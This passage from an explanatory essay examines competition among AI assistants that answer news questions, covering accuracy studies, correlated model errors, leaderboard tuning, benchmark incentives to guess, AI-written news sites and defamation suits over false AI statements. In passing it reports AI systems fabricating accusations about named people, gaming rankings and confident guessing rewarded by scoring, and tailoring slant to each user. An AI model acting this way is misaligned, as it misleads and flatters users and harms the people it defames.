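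The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, came closer to repeating an earlier BBC test. In that test, in December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded the same four assistants and found significant problems in 45 per cent of answers.

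The EBU reports some improvement since the BBC's study, but warns that the two overall figures are not directly comparable because the later study includes many more broadcasters. The figures also measure more than accuracy. EBU (2025) reports that only 20 per cent of the answers in the later study had major accuracy problems, and that Gemini's poor result of 76 per cent was largely due to how it credited sources. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure in July 2026.

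A fair comparison would put the same questions to old and new versions of a chatbot on the same day, because a question about a recent event gets easier as more outlets cover it. Testers would have to keep the questions secret so that companies couldn't correct their chatbots' answers in advance. They would also need to use the apps the public uses, ask each question several times, count refusals separately and hide each chatbot's name from the graders.

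Suzgun and colleagues met one of these conditions by including an older model, GPT-4o mini. It got 69 per cent of the questions right, 16 points below GPT-5. But GPT-4o mini is also smaller, so its age accounts for only part of the gap.

### Whether users choose the more accurate chatbot

ChatGPT's popularity does not seem to depend on how well it does in these tests. In August 2026, 70 to 85 per cent of people who asked chatbots about the main American parties or the midterms used ChatGPT, according to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*. ChatGPT did well in that summer's tests, but it was already the most widely used chatbot in February, when it did worse on the day's news than the leading models from Google, Anthropic and xAI.

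Its users may have stayed out of habit, or because it was better at other things. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more willing to return to a chatbot when it ran on a newer model, so people notice some differences in quality. To learn whether they care about accuracy in news, researchers could show an independent accuracy ranking to a random half of a group of users and record which chatbots everyone used afterwards.

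About half of the American adults who get news from chatbots say they have come across information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). But *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links it provides. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may discover the mistake only when it is too late to register, and still won't know which rival chatbot would have given the right date.

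## How the market for AI answers differs from the market for newspapers

A newspaper prints its mistakes where its rivals can read them. In 1835 the *Commercial Advertiser* could dispute the *Sun*'s moon story because anyone could buy a copy of the paper. An AI assistant gives each answer to one person, so competitors seldom get a chance to see it and contradict it.

### Private answers

Even the person a false AI answer describes may be unable to find out who received it. In October 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI models, including invented accusations of rape. He said false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 people, a number that came from Google's AI. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) recounts that Google called the figure unreliable because Starbuck himself argued that the AI routinely made things up about him. Google's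 records might show the true number, but outsiders can't see them.

An AI may give a different answer when asked the same question again. *Ask Again* (2026) compared the ranked lists ChatGPT gave when asked the same question repeatedly. Even when ChatGPT ran the same search and cited the same websites, the lists had an average similarity of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means identical.

However, users can check an answer faster than newspaper readers could. The editor in New Haven waited two days for more New York papers to arrive, but an AI user can ask a second assistant the same question in seconds, often for free. Most assistants also provide links. When Suzgun and colleagues told six models to cite their sources, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 gave at least one web address in about 98 per cent of replies, and Grok 4 in 88 per cent.

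But the linked page may not support the answer, and few users click on it. As in the cracked bridge example, occasional checking may not be enough to keep a source honest.

Some AI answers are public. On the social network X, people can reply to a post to ask Grok or Perplexity whether it is true, and everyone can read the answer. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that when both chatbots judged the same post, they agreed about 53 per cent of the time. In about 14 per cent of cases, one called the post true and the other false, so readers can at least see that one of them is wrong.

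### Shared mistakes

A second assistant is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

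Suppose two assistants each answer 80 per cent of such questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and an answer they agree on will be wrong about one time in 50. If instead both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, an answer they agree on will be wrong about one time in 11. Agreement still makes an answer more reliable, but by much less than the user might assume.

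Asking more assistants may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without the answer key could not have known which model to trust.

These tests may overstate the problem for news, because one tempting wrong option or a faulty question can mislead models that have little else in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident about the errors they shared. However, it compared them on only 46 questions and lists flawed questions as one possible cause.

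Researchers also disagree about how similar the models' open-ended answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, gave answers that fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and found more than two groups for each of 12 topics. According to *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for repeated answers from the same model. Asking a second assistant therefore adds more variety than asking the first one again, at least in creative writing.

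Assistants also differ in which news outlets they cite most. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the most-cited outlet was Reuters for OpenAI's models, India Times for Google's and the BBC for Perplexity's. Users who compare assistants therefore get some independent evidence, unless the outlets are all repeating one agency's report.

#### When AI learns from opinions it has shaped

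AI can also make people's beliefs less independent. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with their own evidence and then repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of people they know. In the model, an AI system learns from everyone's current beliefs and gives back a weighted average, which people also take into account.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group. The majority's evidence points to a value of 1 and the minority's to 0, so the average of everyone's evidence is 0.67. People are five times as likely to have contact with a given member of their own group as with a given member of the other. Without AI, everyone eventually settles on 0.76, which gives the majority's evidence too much weight. The table shows what Acemoglu and colleagues' formula predicts if an AI system weights each group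 in proportion to its size.

| Weight people give the AI | AI updates very slowly | AI updates almost completely each round |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups give it 50% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Majority gives it 10%, minority 90% | 0.67 | 0.79 |

An AI that updates very slowly keeps repeating its original, fair average, while one that updates quickly learns from conversations in which the majority already has too much influence. In the bottom row, the minority also replaces most of its own evidence with the AI's answer, while the majority keeps its own. As a result, everyone ends up further from the right value than they would without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if updating is fast enough, no choice of weights reliably improves beliefs across different societies.

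This model has no new evidence arriving after the start, so it does not show that assistants should be slow to learn about breaking news. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in the model, replacing several specialised sources, such as local newspapers, with one general-purpose AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. They leave competition between several such AIs to future research. Competing AIs that learn from the same web pages may together behave much like a single one.

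### A different slant for each user

A newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, but an assistant can choose a different one for each user. In the example from Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, where the data were 0, a monopoly newspaper printed 0 and two rivals printed −3 and 3. An assistant that knew each user's belief would report a number halfway between the data and that belief, so someone who believed 4 would receive 2 and someone who believed 0 would receive 0, the true figure.

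Tailoring answers to each user's views would therefore produce less slant than two rival newspapers do. It would produce more slant than a monopoly newspaper does, except for users whose views are in the middle. But it would remove the benefit of comparing rivals, because two assistants that know the same user's views may slant their answers the same way.

A single online newspaper can already offer a range of slants. Capozza and colleagues describe an analysis of hard news from the 100 most-visited American news sites in 2019, in which differences between outlets accounted for only a third of the variation in slant, and differences between articles in the same outlet accounted for the rest. But anyone can look up those articles, while normally only the user sees an answer that an AI has tailored to them.

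Language can divide users in the same way. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed in Spanish or French, depending on the language and on whether the questions were economic or social. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that users who can't see a difference can't protest against it or change assistants because of it. But they also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few significant differences across five Western European languages.

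Some companies openly market their AI as a political alternative. Elon Musk's xAI promoted Grok as an answer to "woke" chatbots. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X, and xAI apologised and changed Grok's instructions. That October xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Musk presented as a rival to Wikipedia. Many of its articles closely copied Wikipedia's, so readers who compared the two would often have found nearly the same text.

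Other companies advertise neutrality. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints and scored how evenly the models treated the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and GPT-5 scored 89. By this measure, Grok, the assistant with the most political marketing, was about as even-handed as its rivals. But Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade the responses. An even-handed model can also be inaccurate, for example if it invents evidence for both sides.

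Lawsuits can also influence a company's political choices. After Starbuck sued Meta over claims that he took part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on its chatbot's political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*.

### What AI companies compete on

AI companies compete partly on published rankings. On LMArena, a popular ranking site, visitors read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. They don't have to check the facts, so a confident or friendly answer can beat a more accurate one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. A version tuned for conversation came second in the ranking, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. LMArena has since adjusted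 its rankings for length and formatting, which removes some ways to rank higher without giving better answers.

Tests with known answers can also encourage errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20 per cent sure of someone's birthday therefore gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing. They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then lose an average of 0.6 points (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

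OpenAI reported that, on a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model was right 24 per cent of the time and wrong 75 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 per cent of the time and wrong 26 per cent, and it declined to answer about half the questions. A ranking based only on right answers would put o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors.

Business customers have stronger reasons than news readers to demand accuracy. If a shop's chatbot states a refund policy that doesn't exist, the shop may have to honour it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for such errors. A business can also check many answers against its own records before choosing a supplier, which few news readers can do. However, an assistant that is reliable on refund policies may not be reliable on the news.

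How consumers pay may matter as well. Capozza and colleagues describe a model by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski in which a social media platform funded by advertising may supply harmful content if this keeps people engaged. A platform that depends on people renewing subscriptions has less reason to do so. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for users of its free and cheapest plans in the United States, and said the ads would not influence answers. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, ads make each extra minute of use worth more to it. But subscriptions don't guarantee accuracy, because subscribers can also reward flattery by renewing.

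### Concentration and switching

Most people who asked chatbots about the 2026 midterms used ChatGPT. When one assistant has such a large share, one mistake can mislead many people. This concentration also makes it easier for a government to influence the answers most people see, because it has fewer companies to win over, as in Besley and Prat's bribery model.

Trying another assistant is easy because most offer a free version. But an assistant that remembers earlier conversations is harder to leave, and many people use whichever one comes with their phone or search engine. In September 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, after ruling the year before that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The order helps rivals reach users, who may still not compare different assistants' answers.

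Many people who get news from AI also use other sources. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* surveyed 1,461 people in Germany in the two weeks before the June 2024 European elections. AI users rarely used it for political information, and those who did so more often tended to get news from more varied sources and to be more interested in politics. Such people are more likely to notice when an assistant contradicts the news. But the survey predates Google's placement of AI answers above its search results in Germany, which also reach people who never chose to use an assistant.

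### Who pays for reporting

AI assistants depend on facts that reporters collect, but they can reduce the money available to pay those reporters. American newspapers had already lost about four-fifths of their 2005 advertising revenue by 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so assistants did not cause that decline. Capozza and colleagues note that newspapers' revenue from readers stayed at about $11 billion a year.

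AI answers give people less reason to visit news sites. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Some of the gap may be due to the kinds of questions people asked, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that need only a short explanation.

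American publishers have had little success in court against this use of their work. On 30 September 2026, Judge Mehta ruled against the education company Chegg and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports his view that their claims rested on an "expectation", not on any agreement with Google. He accepted that Google's AI features may reduce traffic to websites but found no violation of competition law, according to MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026). In March he had dismissed a case by two small newspaper publishers, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers' antitrust case against Google*.

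Some AI companies pay for news. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Together, these deals are worth about $75 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the fall in newspapers' annual advertising revenue. Large publishers with valuable archives can also make such deals more easily than a local paper with three reporters.

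Competition between AI companies could make this problem worse. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and its findings are worth $20,000 to each of five AI companies. A single company serving the whole market would gain $100,000 and might pay for the investigation. None of the five would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to repeat the findings after a rival had paid. An exclusive licence would restore the incentive to pay, but users of the other four assistants might never learn the facts.

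In the longer term, people might also stop gathering knowledge that others rely on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, models people who can either learn for themselves or take an AI's advice. Better advice improves their decisions at first but gives them less reason to learn, and in some versions of the model general knowledge eventually disappears. For news, the outcome depends on whether AI companies start paying for reporting before much of it disappears.

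### News sites with no reputation to lose

AI has also made it very cheap to start a news site. By May 2023, NewsGuard had found 49 sites that published AI-written news with little or no human oversight. Two years later, it had found more than 1,200.

A publisher that expects each reader to visit only once has little reason to worry that carelessness will drive readers away. If an article costs one cent to produce and earns two cents from advertising, the publisher makes a profit even if no reader returns. It can also abandon a discredited site and open another under a new name.

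Established newspapers use AI too. Russell and colleagues examined 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, published in the summer of 2025. They estimated that about 9 per cent were at least partly written by AI, and the newspapers rarely told readers. This does not show that the articles were wrong, and the newspapers still had reputations to protect.

A website with few readers can still spread false claims widely if AI assistants repeat them. NewsGuard reported that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites with few visitors, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In a test in early 2025, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots did so in only 5 per cent of answers, mostly on subjects with little reliable coverage. If they are right, these sites do the most damage where reputable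 newspapers have stopped reporting.

So far, assistants seem to rely heavily on fairly few sources. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, the top 20 sources accounted for 67 per cent of news citations by OpenAI's models, 32 per cent by Google's and 29 per cent by Perplexity's. This makes it harder for new sites, honest or not, to get noticed. But there is still room for little-known sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search tools, found that ChatGPT cited nearly 15 sources in an average reply.

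### Lawsuits over false answers

The Fox settlement showed how expensive a false report can be when its victim can sue, but courts have not yet imposed similar costs on AI companies. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (報新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese article, reviewed five disputes over false AI statements about people or companies. None of the five had ended in an award of damages by mid-November 2026.

OpenAI won one of these cases in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled that Walters had not proved negligence or harm, and that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the answer. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* explains that ChatGPT had warned Riehl it couldn't open the document, and that he found out within about ninety minutes that the claim was untrue.

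If warnings are enough to protect a company, it can reduce its legal risk without making its answers more accurate. A German court rejected that defence in May 2026, after Google's AI summaries falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Google argued that users knew not to trust AI blindly and could check the links. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements (Connor 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). They ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*). The ruling was preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

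In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law does not cover text that a company's own AI writes. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* describes rulings on related uses of AI. In one case, a court said a website kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In others, the same court suggested that a website might lose its protection by using AI to rewrite advertisements.

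Public figures must also prove actual malice. This is difficult because an AI company may not know about a false sentence its system has just composed, so people who sue often rely on their earlier complaints. Starbuck says he had warned Google repeatedly since 2023. In July 2026 Judge Adams let the case continue under Delaware's lenient rules for the early stages of a lawsuit, but left the new questions about AI for later.

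James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is making a similar argument in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that Google's AI said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that Google privately apologised after he complained, but that its AI kept making false statements about him, including calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September 2026. A newspaper can correct an article once, but an AI company has to stop its system from generating new versions of the error. If courts accept an earlier complaint as evidence of malice, AI companies will have more reason to prevent false answers about people who complain, but little extra reason to check answers about anyone else.
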